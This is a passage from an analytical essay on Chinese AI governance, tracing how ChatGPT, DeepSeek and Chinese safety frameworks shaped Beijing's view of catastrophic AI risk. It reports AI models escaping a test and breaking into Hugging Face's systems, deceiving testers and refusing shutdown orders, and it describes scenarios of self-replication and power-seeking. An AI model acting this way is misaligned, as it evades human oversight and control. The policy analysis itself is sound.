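Most likely, Chinese scientists supplied the content and AlphaGo helped them get attention and money. The two professors claimed only that the match had cleared the way for new funding. This fits the gradual build-up view, in which foreign events mainly affect the pace. It also counts against the idea that evidence of powerful AI makes Beijing careful. Chinese leaders saw a foreign machine do something experts had expected to take another decade, and they responded by trying to catch up.

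### ChatGPT and the rules of 2023

The case for a foreign cause is much stronger with ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, five days after Chinese regulators signed rules on "deep synthesis", their term for AI-generated media. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, points out that those rules technically already covered tools like ChatGPT. Yet on 11 April 2023, three months after those rules took effect, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI. Regulators would have had little reason to write new rules on almost the same subject so soon unless something had changed.

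In DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum held that month, Sheehan said that the deep synthesis rules were really about fake images and audio, and that the CAC rushed out new rules when ChatGPT became a sensation and Chinese companies raced to copy it. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, added that censors were used to blocking websites and searching for forbidden words, which does not work on a chatbot that composes a new answer for every user.

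The draft made companies responsible for everything their systems produced and required them to ensure that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, a standard nobody could meet. Chinese scholars proposed changes, and Baidu, which had just released a chatbot to a limited group, quietly lobbied for similar ones. The final rules came out in July and took effect on 15 August. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires companies only to take effective measures to improve their data, and places "equal emphasis on development and security".

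The risks it covers are mostly about content and individual rights: subversion, separatism, terrorism, discrimination, false information, breaches of privacy and copyright, and children's overreliance on chatbots. It contains nothing about AI systems escaping human control. It also exempts companies and institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, although the draft had covered research and development. The exemption makes sense for censorship, because an unreleased model cannot spread forbidden ideas, but it leaves a serious gap for loss of control, because a dangerous system could escape from a laboratory before its release.

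On 28 April 2023, the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body of 24 members, issued a statement calling for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), for building an environment for innovation and for preventing risks. Heide notes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that this was the first Politburo readout to promote the technology, and that translators render the Chinese term as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The choice of translation greatly affects the meaning. Jiang and Feng, in the South China Morning Post, took the statement to mean that China's leaders were publicly worried about AGI. But in the state broadcaster CGTN's account (2023), the sentence comes just after calls for electric vehicles, charging points and a better power grid.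 In that context, it reads mainly as a call to build an industry, with a reminder to be careful.

The city of Beijing interpreted it that way too. Within weeks it announced plans to subsidise computing power for developers of large models and share training data with them. It also wanted independent organisations to test models and researchers to do more work on "intent alignment", which means getting an AI system to do what people intend.

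ChatGPT's release was one of several shocks in those months. DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* pairs it with the American export controls of October 2022, which restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The economy was also in trouble, with growth falling to 3.1% in 2022 and youth unemployment reaching 21.3% the following June. Any of these could explain why Beijing wanted to help its AI companies, but only ChatGPT explains why the CAC suddenly needed rules for chatbots. Economic weakness probably helped to soften those rules before July.

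A purely domestic scandal can also lead Beijing to regulate AI, without any foreign release. In September 2020, a Chinese magazine article described how food delivery companies' algorithms pushed drivers to run red lights, sometimes with fatal results, and it went viral. In August 2021, the CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms that included protection for these workers. Advisers who helped draft them told Sheehan that the article was the reason. One of the companies later told the government that its algorithm now produced four estimates of each delivery time and used the longest.

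Those rules also help to explain why the CAC could respond to ChatGPT in only four and a half months. They created a registry in which companies must describe their algorithms and assess their security, and the generative AI rules reused it. A short lag can therefore reflect preparation as well as alarm. The state security minister's article appeared five months after the first news of Mythos, which is not especially slow compared with the CAC's response to ChatGPT, although the CAC drafted a regulation in that slightly shorter time.

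ChatGPT affected the Chinese discussion of catastrophic risk, mainly among scientists. In his 2024 article on Chinese views of AI safety, Sheehan writes that Andrew Yao had raised the subject in talks since about 2020 but did so more often and more urgently in 2023. That June, a leading Beijing laboratory held a full day of discussions on the safety of frontier AI with Chinese and Western scientists. These discussions had little influence on the new rules. ChatGPT had also raised concerns about content, which a powerful regulator was already pursuing.

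### DeepSeek's success at home

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and it performed about as well as the best American models. In the policy cycle described in the Carnegie Endowment history, Beijing tightened control once it felt China was strong. This suggests that Beijing's caution does not come only from fear of foreign systems. If that were the only cause, a Chinese success like R1 should have reduced it.

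The industrial policy that followed largely continued earlier policy. The leadership had announced the AI+ initiative in 2024, before R1. DeepSeek's cheap, downloadable models then made it much easier for hospitals, hotels and local governments to take part. The East Asian Institute's *China's AI takes off* (January 2026) names the AI+ guideline as the main domestic policy for spreading the technology, alongside an action plan for shaping global rules.

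Some controls did tighten. The Carnegie Endowment history reports that officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, screened its potential investors and told recruiters to stop approaching its staff. Some employees reportedly gave up their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. Beijing also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. These measures restricted researchers' freedom in order to keep valuable knowledge in China, and would not stop a model from behaving dangerously.

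In March regulators adopted rules on labelling AI-generated content. These are also weak evidence of a reaction to R1, because they extended labelling requirements from the deep synthesis rules of 2022.

The clearest statement on risk came in late April, when Xi led a Politburo study session on AI. He spoke of "unprecedented" risks and, in CSET's translation of the official account, called for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Experts in DigiChina's *Forum* disagreed about how much had changed:

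- Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called it Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far, and expected regulation to follow soon.
- Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI pointed out that earlier documents from 2021 and February 2025 had mentioned similar mechanisms. They thought that Xi had amplified existing policy without redirecting it.
- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University, was struck by how little the message had changed. The account did not mention language models, agents or AGI, and the invited expert specialised in older fields such as computer vision.

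Wagner and Zhou's reading fits the evidence best. The language on safety was stronger and took up a whole paragraph, where such documents usually give the subject a sentence or two, but it did not say which risks Xi meant. It still counts somewhat against the pressure view, because Xi gave his strongest warning about AI up to then three months after a Chinese company's success, when Washington was showing little interest in safety talks. The cynical account of Chinese safety talk would predict that Xi would drop the subject after such a success, but he did not. The session did show some foreign influence, however. Triolo read Xi's call for home-grown chips and software as a direct response to American controls.

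### How climate change became a Chinese problem

In his August 2026 essay, Chan traces how China's leaders came to see climate change as a threat to China itself.

China joined climate diplomacy early, as a founding member in 1988 of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. But it resisted binding commitments through many rounds of negotiations. Its main worry was getting enough energy. In the 1980s and 1990s, industry grew so fast that peak electricity demand often exceeded what the country could generate by 10 to 20 percent, and some regions regularly lost power. Chinese negotiators argued that industrialised countries had caused most of the past emissions and should bear more of the cost.

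In a 2007 speech, President Hu Jintao was still arguing that developed countries should cut their emissions first and help poorer countries to do the same. He said that for most developing countries "the foremost priority is economic development and improving people's livelihoods". Some Chinese commentators went much further and wrote of a "low-carbon conspiracy" (低碳阴谋), in which the West was using climate change to hold back China's growth. Chan says this was far from the mainstream view but had some influential supporters.

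Meanwhile, twelve government agencies had spent four years studying what a warmer climate would do to China. Their National Assessment Report on Climate Change, published in 2006, found that warming was already threatening the country's fragile ecosystems and food supply, partly through worsening droughts. In 2011 the 12th Five-Year Plan, which set the country's economic priorities, made clean technology a core part of China's development. The talk of a conspiracy then stopped, and Chan leaves open whether the government censored it.

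Foreign pressure seems to have done little to cause this change directly. China responded to it with two decades of refusals, and Hu was still refusing a year after the assessment. Pressure may have helped indirectly, since a government that must keep going to climate talks has a reason to find out how exposed it is. But China's commitment has outlasted the pressure. Gittings (2025), in *Existential Risk*, reports that Xi promised the United Nations in September 2025 that China would cut its emissions by 7 to 10 percent by 2035. That same week, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that climate change was a "con job".

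Domestic damage gave Chinese leaders a reason to care about climate change that did not depend on foreigners, and the Party still cites such damage when it explains the issue. In June 2026, the People's Daily linked extreme weather caused by climate change to risks to farming, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 11 June 2026* (2026). Although climate science was international, Chinese research made the damage credible, because officials could less easily dismiss a warning about Chinese harvests as a Western plot when it came from twelve of their own agencies.

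Industrial opportunity is the hardest factor to separate from the others. China is the world's largest importer of oil and gas, and it now makes most of the world's solar panels, wind turbines and batteries. Chan argues that such self-interest can't fully explain China's climate policy, because a country worried only about energy security would keep burning coal, which China has in abundance, and wouldn't work so hard to reduce emissions from steel and cement. The argument is good but not decisive, because coal smoke was also polluting Chinese cities, and a large home market for solar panels helps the companies that export them. The dates suggest that opportunity mattered a great deal. The assessment came out in 2006, Hu still put growth first in 2007, and the big change in economic planning came in 2011, when clean technology had become a way to grow.

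### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The climate case supports the domestic-interest view and shows that claims of a Western plot can fade. State media's attacks on Amodei's slowdown proposal closely resemble the "low-carbon conspiracy" theory, which lost prominence in public debate within a few years. But several conditions that helped on climate are missing for catastrophic AI risk.

The twelve agencies could study rainfall, rivers and harvests, and point to climate damage that had already happened. A similar Chinese study of AI could count cyberattacks, fraud cases and lost jobs. But humans have never lost control of AI on a catastrophic scale, so researchers would have to assess that risk from experiments, smaller accidents and expert judgement. Such a study might well make Beijing act on cybercrime while leaving officials as divided as before about the worst outcomes.

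Climate change was also slow enough to give the government time to study it. About nine years passed between the start of the assessment and the 2011 plan. ChatGPT is only four years old, and Chinese companies match many American advances within months. Starting late on emissions makes the damage worse, but cutting them still helps, whereas a government that acts only after losing control of a powerful AI system may be unable to recover.

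The largest difference between climate and AI safety is that clean technology was profitable. Parts of AI safety can be profitable too. In 2023 the Chinese security company QiAnXin was exploring services to help AI developers meet the new rules, and a business might grow around testing agents or protecting networks. But nobody has found a comparable way to make money from holding back a profitable model. If industrial opportunity was the main reason China acted on climate, the comparison gives good reason to expect China to spend on AI security, but much less reason to expect restraint.

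Beijing has imposed large costs on its own industries without any such reward. Between 2020 and 2022 it stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and nearly destroyed a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. These cases show that lost profits alone don't stop the Party once it believes a business threatens its goals. But the Party could already see how these companies affected society. It also acted at a time of confidence, when the economy grew 8.4% in a single year. The economy has been much weaker since then, and a threat from future AI systems is harder to see.

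Rivalry also makes restraint harder on AI than on climate, because a country that delays a powerful model might leave its rivals with a better weapon, a risk it doesn't run by burning less coal. China could easily adapt Hu's 2007 argument to AI by saying that the leading country has created most of the danger and should slow down first. On emissions, that argument worked while China was poor and had a small share of the historical total, but it became much less convincing once China was the world's largest emitter. On AI, Beijing can keep making it as long as American models lead.

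## What Chinese official documents say about catastrophic risk

Since 2024, Chinese officials have warned other officials in writing that AI is dangerous. A government can give such warnings while still insisting that its rival slow down first. The table below places the main texts on the ladder of seriousness. Each text's rung covers only loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, because some of the same bodies have gone much further on other subjects, above all political content.

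| Date | Text | Issued by | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Party Central Committee | Mention |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | TC260, guided by the CAC | Analysis |
| February 2025 | National emergency plan | Party and State Council | Mention |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | TC260 and CNCERT, guided by the CAC | Voluntary standard |
| July 2026 | Speech in Shanghai | Xi Jinping | Mention |
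| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | TC260, guided by the CAC | Voluntary standard |
| November 2026 | Article in *Qiushi* | "Qing Yuan" | Mention |

None of these texts binds developers, so none reaches the fourth rung. Texts from politically senior bodies are also rarely detailed. The Central Committee gave AI safety a single clause, while the English version of the latest framework from TC260, a technical committee, is about 80 pages long.

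### The first warnings, 2024 and early 2025

The Third Plenum's clause named no particular danger. Sheehan makes a good argument that the leadership had large public hazards in mind, but the clause belongs at the bottom of the ladder because it doesn't say so itself.

Two months later, TC260's first framework was far more explicit. According to The Straits Times, it contained China's first explicit scenario of a future loss of control. The framework states that nobody can rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking external power, until it competes with humans for control. This qualifies as analysis because it describes how a disaster could happen. A system that can get its own computing power can run copies of itself, so shutting down one copy would not stop the others.

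The same framework warned that AI could greatly reduce the expertise a person needs to design, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

*China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, describes the framework as non-binding guidance for developers, service providers and users, and compares it to the voluntary risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. AGORA's catalogue entry, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, classes it as a document mainly for the private sector.

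In February 2025, a revised national emergency plan listed AI incidents among the emergencies that officials should prepare for. Listing a hazard gives ministries and provinces a reason to write contingency plans and decide who is in charge. The listing shows that the leadership considers AI a possible source of emergencies, but it reveals little about how bad the leadership thinks they could get, because "AI incident" could cover both a failure in a hospital's software and a model that nobody can shut down. Xi used similar language about early warning and emergency response at the Politburo study session two months later.

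### Framework 2.0

TC260 and CNCERT released the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from a European office that follows Chinese standards, found that the new version kept the structure of the first but classified risks in more detail and added principles for grading them. The wording on catastrophic risk changed as follows.

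| Danger | Framework 1.0 | Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden leap in intelligence | Not part of the scenario | AI may make sudden and unexpected leaps |
| Self-replication | Future AI might copy itself | It might do so after a leap |
| Power-seeking | AI might seek external power and compete with humans for control | The same outcome, after a leap |
| Nuclear, biological and chemical knowledge | AI could lower the expertise needed for such weapons | Extremists could get the knowledge through AI systems; developers should keep sensitive material out of training data |

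The most important addition is the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) quotes the passage in English, including the phrase "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence". If AI improved steadily, regulators could tighten the rules as it became more dangerous, but a sudden leap could take a system from harmless to uncontrollable between one annual framework and the next. An official who believed this could not sensibly wait for clear evidence of AGI before acting, since the evidence and the danger might arrive together. The passage therefore makes it harder to defend the view that China will take catastrophic risk seriously only after such evidence, although Chinese officials may not believe everything their technical committees write.

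The second version reaches the third rung because its drafters also proposed countermeasures. Sheehan and Singer report that a new appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first. In it, the drafters recommend that people keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers build in "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

These measures leave a gap for open-weight models. A circuit breaker works only if the person who wants to stop the system controls the computers it runs on, and the developer of an open-weight model doesn't control the computers running other people's copies. The drafters warned that open models could make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. But Sheehan and Singer found the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it amounted to better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.

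The passage on weapons has a similar weakness. It warns of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, meaning that dangerous information could get out, not that an AI could escape its operators. The fear is that terrorists would get this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them to write its answer. Removing sensitive material from the training data reduces what the model memorises, but doesn't by itself keep the model from looking up such material later.

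Scholars close to the process treated the extreme risks as significant. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an explainer that the new version brought existential risks into policy considerations. Another expert interpretation, on the CAC's website, said a new principle of "preventing loss of control" was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development. These explainers are not policy, but the CAC chose to publish the second one, about a year before *Qiushi* used similar language.

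The document still listed catastrophic risks alongside almost thirty others. Sheehan and Singer note that China has made binding AI rules mainly to control political content, and they do not expect that to change. They also conclude that China gives more weight to development than to risk, in both rhetoric and practice.

The framework's scale for grading AI risks could matter more than its scenarios. It grades risks by how intelligent the system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for this grading. A regulator using such a scale could treat models more strictly as they became more capable, without ever having to decide whether AGI had arrived. If TC260 turned the scale into a binding standard, Beijing would be committed to tightening controls gradually, rather than all at once as under the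 threshold view.

The framework is weaker evidence of China's own concern if it was written mainly for foreigners, since it could then be part of an effort to look responsible. Sheehan and Singer considered this possibility because TC260 published official English translations of both versions and presented the first as a way of carrying out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. They concluded that the audience was mostly domestic. TC260 released the second version during China's annual cybersecurity week rather than waiting for the United Nations General Assembly the following week, where China instead promoted an initiative on spreading AI through the economy.

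### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 by saying that AI should always remain under human control and that the authorities should pay close attention to the risks within AI systems and from their use. The demand for human control dates from 2021.

Xi asked four questions about AI, which Chinese media now call the "questions of the times". Zhong Yan's commentary on the *Qiushi* website (2026) lists them: how people should live with machines that have begun to think, how to guarantee safety when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when the gap between countries keeps widening. At least the first two leave room to discuss loss of control.

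Xi then made four proposals. The first was openness, with countries sharing the gains from AI and letting innovation drive development. Only the second was about risk. The other two called for respect among civilisations and better global governance. Mint reports that Xi followed his line about human control by calling on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a reference to American limits on chip exports. He therefore presented American restrictions as an obstacle to safe AI, and gave no indication that safety might require China to build something more slowly.

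In the best-known line of the speech, Xi compared AI to a *qianlima* (千里马), a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day. He wanted it to run both fast and steadily. Two days later, an editorial on the *Qiushi* website (2026) explained that AI needs stability to avoid recklessness and speed to avoid stagnation. Its examples of risk were biased algorithms, people seeing only information that suits them, misuse of data and a widening gap between rich and poor. It did not mention an AI escaping human control, so the Party's own commentators did not immediately take Xi to be talking about catastrophe.

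That changed within the week, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In his commentary of 24 July, Zhong Yan cited the incident, wrote that a growing number of people saw loss of control as a real risk, and treated Xi's speech as the answer to that risk. The same sentence from Xi could therefore support an essay on loss of control five days after it had supported one on biased algorithms.

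Zhong's position also shows how hard it is to combine openness with control. He encouraged countries to support open-source AI, and he asked leading companies to put guardrails on their models before deployment. He did not say what should happen when a company publishes a model's parameters and users remove the guardrails.

### Framework 3.0

As the press reported, TC260 has released a third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework. It did so on 14 September, at the opening of cybersecurity week, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency. The drafters worked under the CAC's guidance and included the China Academy of Cyberspace Research, the CAC's centre for data and technology support, research institutes and companies. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean analysis of the text, counts 26 organisations among them.

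The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens with a sentence nearly identical to one in Xi's speech, and the document describes itself as a search for the right answers to his four questions. A speech can matter even without legal force, because every agency that writes about AI afterwards has to show that it is following him.

The new warning about self-improvement comes at the end of a paragraph on hacking and the growing connection between AI and the physical world. The text says that AI has already shown a tendency to accelerate itself, with models learning, optimising and recursively improving on their own. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) shortens this to a warning about a trend that could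 exceed human control. The Chinese text is a little more careful, because it presents the acceleration as a fact but leaves the loss of control as an open question.

Even so, the tone has changed considerably in two years. In 2024 the drafters could not rule out a dangerous future AI. In 2025 they wrote that AI may make sudden leaps. By 2026 they had stopped treating the early steps of the scenario as distant and were describing something they believed had begun. These statements are about different steps, so they don't form a single forecast that keeps getting worse. For example, a model that helps to improve its successor is not necessarily seeking power.

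The third version also pays much more attention to AI agents, with an appendix on them that takes up 14 pages of the English text. OhmyNews compares its recommendations to how a company manages staff. Each agent should get an identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve high-risk operations. When an agent is retired, its operator should cancel its credentials and remove any processes still running. Several of these steps would make a misbehaving agent easier to stop. They would also help against ordinary fraud and software failure, and the CAC's May 2026 policy on agents had already addressed some of the same issues.

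Other additions relate more directly to loss of control. According to OhmyNews, they cover models that deceived their testers and refused orders to shut down. The framework also includes guidelines for research and development, a stage that the CAC's binding 2023 rules largely exempt. Laboratories therefore now have official advice on dangerous models they have not released, but they face no penalty for ignoring it.

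In its opening principles, the document calls promoting innovation the "first" task (第一要务) and preventing risk the starting point and purpose of the work. OhmyNews highlights a clause that lists supply disruptions caused by some countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. Chinese drafters evidently mean something broader by AI safety than most American researchers do, and they consider American policy one of the dangers. The Chinese texts describe both fears that OhmyNews divides between the two countries when it concludes that China fears technology escaping the order of the state and society, while the United States fears technology escaping humans. Still, the contrast helps explain why catastrophic risks appear beside threats to ideology.

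The foreign ministry immediately used the new framework in its diplomacy, although the document is mainly domestic. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained about American fearmongering. The next day, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), he called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control" and cited the framework as part of China's response. The two statements are consistent if Beijing accepts that the danger exists but rejects the people who were proposing a slowdown.

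### The *Qiushi* article

The article that drew the most foreign attention appeared in *Qiushi*'s 22nd issue of 2026, on 16 November. Its title translates roughly as *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026). The byline gives no title or institution, so Qing Yuan (青原) may be a pen name, which Party publications often use for work by their own staff or by a group.

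The famous sentence claims that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. It also raises the possibility that AI may develop goals that differ from what people expect during an intelligence explosion (*zhineng baofa*, 智能爆发), and that there may even be major safety risks that threaten human survival.

Translators have mostly rendered *zhineng baofa* as "intelligence explosion", the Western term for a rapid rise in AI ability driven by self-improvement. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take it as the looser "intelligence burst". *Baofa* can describe a volcanic eruption or the outbreak of an epidemic, so either translation is possible. The context favours "intelligence explosion". Earlier in the article, Qing Yuan writes that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution, and that traditional evaluation methods cannot easily predict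 the limits of their abilities. The worry that an AI will acquire the wrong goals during such a process is also standard in the Western argument. Even with the looser translation, the sentence would still mention the threat to human survival.

Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. A comparison with Zhong Yan's July commentary supports his view. Zhong published on the journal's website, attributed the most alarming estimates to foreigners such as Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk, and included the views of the sceptic Yann LeCun. Qing Yuan published in the journal itself, named no foreign expert as the source of the warning and mentioned no sceptic. The idea had already appeared in the explainer on the CAC's website, but the Party had not published it so prominently before.

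The argument that policy has not changed is also strong, and most of it rests on the article itself. The sentence about the threat to human survival comes at the end of a long paragraph on risks that cross borders, after faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan concludes from these examples that no single country can cope alone, which supports China's existing position that the United Nations and other broad organisations should govern AI. Qing Yuan uses the threat to human survival as the most dramatic example in an argument for multilateral diplomacy.

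Much of the rest of the article is about unequal development and American conduct. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of venture investment in the industry, and criticizes "certain countries", chiefly meaning the United States, for repeated export controls and for forming exclusive clubs outside the UN. On domestic policy, the article recommends firm red lines and human control, largely in Xi's words, and reasonable room for companies to experiment. It does not propose slowing down or say where the red lines should be.

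The practical proposals are even less ambitious. Because mistrust between the major powers is deep, Qing Yuan suggests starting with less sensitive subjects: climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and services that benefit ordinary people. The article mentions joint assessment of AI risks only as an example of cooperation that has become difficult. Qing Yuan would therefore postpone the subject most relevant to the warning about human survival until countries trust each other more.

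Views in the Party's theoretical press also differ. In June 2026, *Red Flag Manuscript*, a sister magazine of *Qiushi*, published three scholars' views on AI. One of them, Yang Jianlei (2026), argued that AI is a tool for extending human abilities and has no consciousness or values of its own. He thought panic about machines replacing people came from ignorance of the technology and could lead to strategic misjudgement. The editors offered the essays for readers' reference, which is a weaker endorsement than publication in *Qiushi*. But the November article appeared only five months later, a short time for the Party to settle such a question, and it may be one side of a continuing argument.

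Both readings of the article can be right, because they answer different questions. Officials who want stricter tests for frontier models can now quote *Qiushi*, and colleagues will find it harder to dismiss the danger as American science fiction. But the article doesn't require any company to change what it does. It came out three days before Xi met Donald Trump at a summit in Shenzhen, but that is weak evidence of a diplomatic purpose because the journal appears twice a month.

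### What the dates imply

TC260 described an AI that copies itself and competes with humans for power 19 months before Claude Mythos became public in April 2026, so Mythos cannot be the reason that scenario entered Chinese documents. The documents also contradict a strict threshold view, because Chinese officials were analysing loss of control long before anyone could point to AGI, and were recommending ways to prevent it by 2025. They do not disprove the weaker view that Beijing will not make large sacrifices before AGI arrives, because they do not require any.

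Even the argument for slowing down appeared in the official press before Mythos. In February 2026, the *People's Daily* (2026) interviewed Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said it would be better to slow down slightly and make superintelligence safe than to lead humanity into disaster. He also warned that the usual method of training AI from human feedback would probably fail on such a system. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an English version under the words "Better slow than sorry". This was a scientist's opinion and not Party policy, but editors at the Party's newspaper chose to publish it. Seven months later, China Daily called Amodei's slowdown proposal self-serving. The contrast suggests that much of the hostility was towards the people proposing a slowdown and the advantage they might gain.

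Cybersecurity week explains the release date of version 3.0 of the framework better than Amodei's proposal does. TC260 had released the previous version during the same week a year earlier. Version 3.0 looks like a response because it came out within days of the proposal, during a loud American debate about extinction.

American events probably influenced the content. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the drafters went from describing what a future AI might do to describing a tendency they could already see, and they added references to models that deceived testers and agents that act in the real world. Mythos and the escapes from testing environments happened in that interval. The gradual build-up view explains this fairly well, since Chinese experts already had the scenario in mind and foreign systems then gave them reasons to treat it as more urgent. We can't tell from these texts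 how far the drafting would have gone without those systems, because Chinese models were also becoming more capable during the same months.

None of this rules out imitation of the Western debate. Self-replication and power-seeking were familiar topics in English-language AI safety research well before 2024. China had also signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk at a British-hosted summit in November 2023. In March 2024, six months before the first framework, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on a list of red lines for AI that included self-replication, power-seeking and help with building weapons. Andrew Yao was among the Chinese signatories. TC260's list resembles this one so closely that the drafters may well have taken it from there.

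If they did, the idea was partly foreign, but it reached the government through Chinese scientists who had helped write it. That is a kind of influence, but it is quite different from fear of an American weapon or a demand from Washington. It resembles Pan Yunhe's part in the 2017 AI plan.

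## What Chinese leaders, scientists and companies believe about AGI

The official texts show what Chinese officials are willing to write about catastrophic AI risk, but they are much weaker evidence of whether anyone in power expects AGI soon, the first premise of the threshold view. China's political leaders have given little public sign that they expect AGI within a few years, and most of their influential advisers seemed to doubt it in 2025. Several company founders say they are building AGI and already use AI to speed up the work. The scientists who warn about superhuman AI don't all think it is close.

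### Political leaders

Sheehan told Thompson in an interview that Xi sees AI as an enabler of a huge number of industries. The name of the AI+ plan reflects this, since it stands for AI plus manufacturing, AI plus scientific research and so on. Sheehan also said that Chinese leaders care about AI far more than any other technology. They can do so without expecting a machine that does everything a skilled person can do.

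Xi's words mostly fit this account. In January 2026 he described AI as "epoch-making", according to TechRadar, but told provincial governments to avoid reckless spending and to integrate AI into existing sectors. In his Shanghai speech in July he compared it with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which were all very important but were still tools that people operated.

Xi's tone on risk became more serious that summer. On 8 July he told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a move from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Nine days later he ended the Shanghai speech with a call to keep refining measures against loss of control. Rebecca Arcesati, a China analyst writing in DigiChina's forum on the speech, called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control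 specific to AI. She didn't conclude that he shares the Western worry about systems with the wrong goals.

Near the end of his speech on AI, Xi quoted a proverb about wise people adapting to change. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) tentatively suggests that Xi was describing his current plan and would revise it if the technology changed. That would give some support to the view that China will take catastrophic AI risk seriously only after evidence of AGI, but Xi didn't say what kind of change he had in mind.

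The strongest evidence that leaders take AGI seriously as a goal is China's 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, which calls for exploring pathways towards *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The term, which the Politburo also used in 2023, can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Zilan Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that it can no longer safely be read as general-purpose AI, because the plan has a separate term for general-purpose large models. But Qian also calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", and the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI.

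The Jamestown Foundation goes further, pointing out that local governments began AGI pilot projects in 2020 and that Shanghai had classified subfields of AGI by April 2025. It also argues that spreading AI through the economy and pursuing frontier research support each other, so Beijing's enthusiasm for applications doesn't show indifference to AGI. This is a good argument that Beijing is pursuing AGI, but it doesn't show when Beijing expects it. Governments often fund research into technologies, such as fusion power, that they don't expect soon.

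### Why the expected date matters

Chan argues that China has little reason to slow down because its companies expect the take-off, the point at which AI's self-improvement could outrun human control, much later than American companies do. American companies think it may be near, Chan writes, so slowing down would give them more time to prepare. Chinese companies would fall further behind now in return for protection against a distant danger. Chan adds that Chinese leaders and founders don't talk as Altman did in 2015, when he wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

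Chan is more confident about the companies than about policymakers, who he says only "seem" to share the companies' outlook. He explains that Chinese companies expect a late take-off partly because they are short of computing power. But OpenAI and Anthropic have far more of it, so the Chinese shortage is no reason to think that an American take-off is far away. A Chinese official could believe that China is years from take-off and the United States is not, and would have a strong motive either to catch up or to seek a joint slowdown.

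Even if take-off is distant, officials have plenty of reasons to act on nearer dangers, and they can do so without believing in AGI. Chan himself reports that Chinese officials quickly warned users about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent tool that could expose them to data leaks and cyberattacks.

### Officials and advisers

In a 2025 article for The Wire China, the researchers Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers were unconvinced that AGI was imminent. The advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also found it unclear whether China's top leaders even wanted AGI as Americans define it. The article predates the Five-Year Plan and the most capable models of 2026, so some of those advisers may have changed their minds.

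Gong Ke, who heads an institute on China's AI development strategy, has publicly put other goals ahead of AGI. According to Qian, he considers getting useful AI to everyone more important for China than pursuing the "grand narrative" of AGI. Someone could hold this view about priorities and still think that AGI was five years away.

Officials' attitudes to safety may depend more on how good Chinese models are than on any forecast of AGI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, says that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of large models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and spoke about it more seriously as those models approached the frontier. Lu leaves open whether this reflects real concern or a wish for credibility abroad. Either way, the change did not require an American demand or agreement that AGI was near.

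### Company founders

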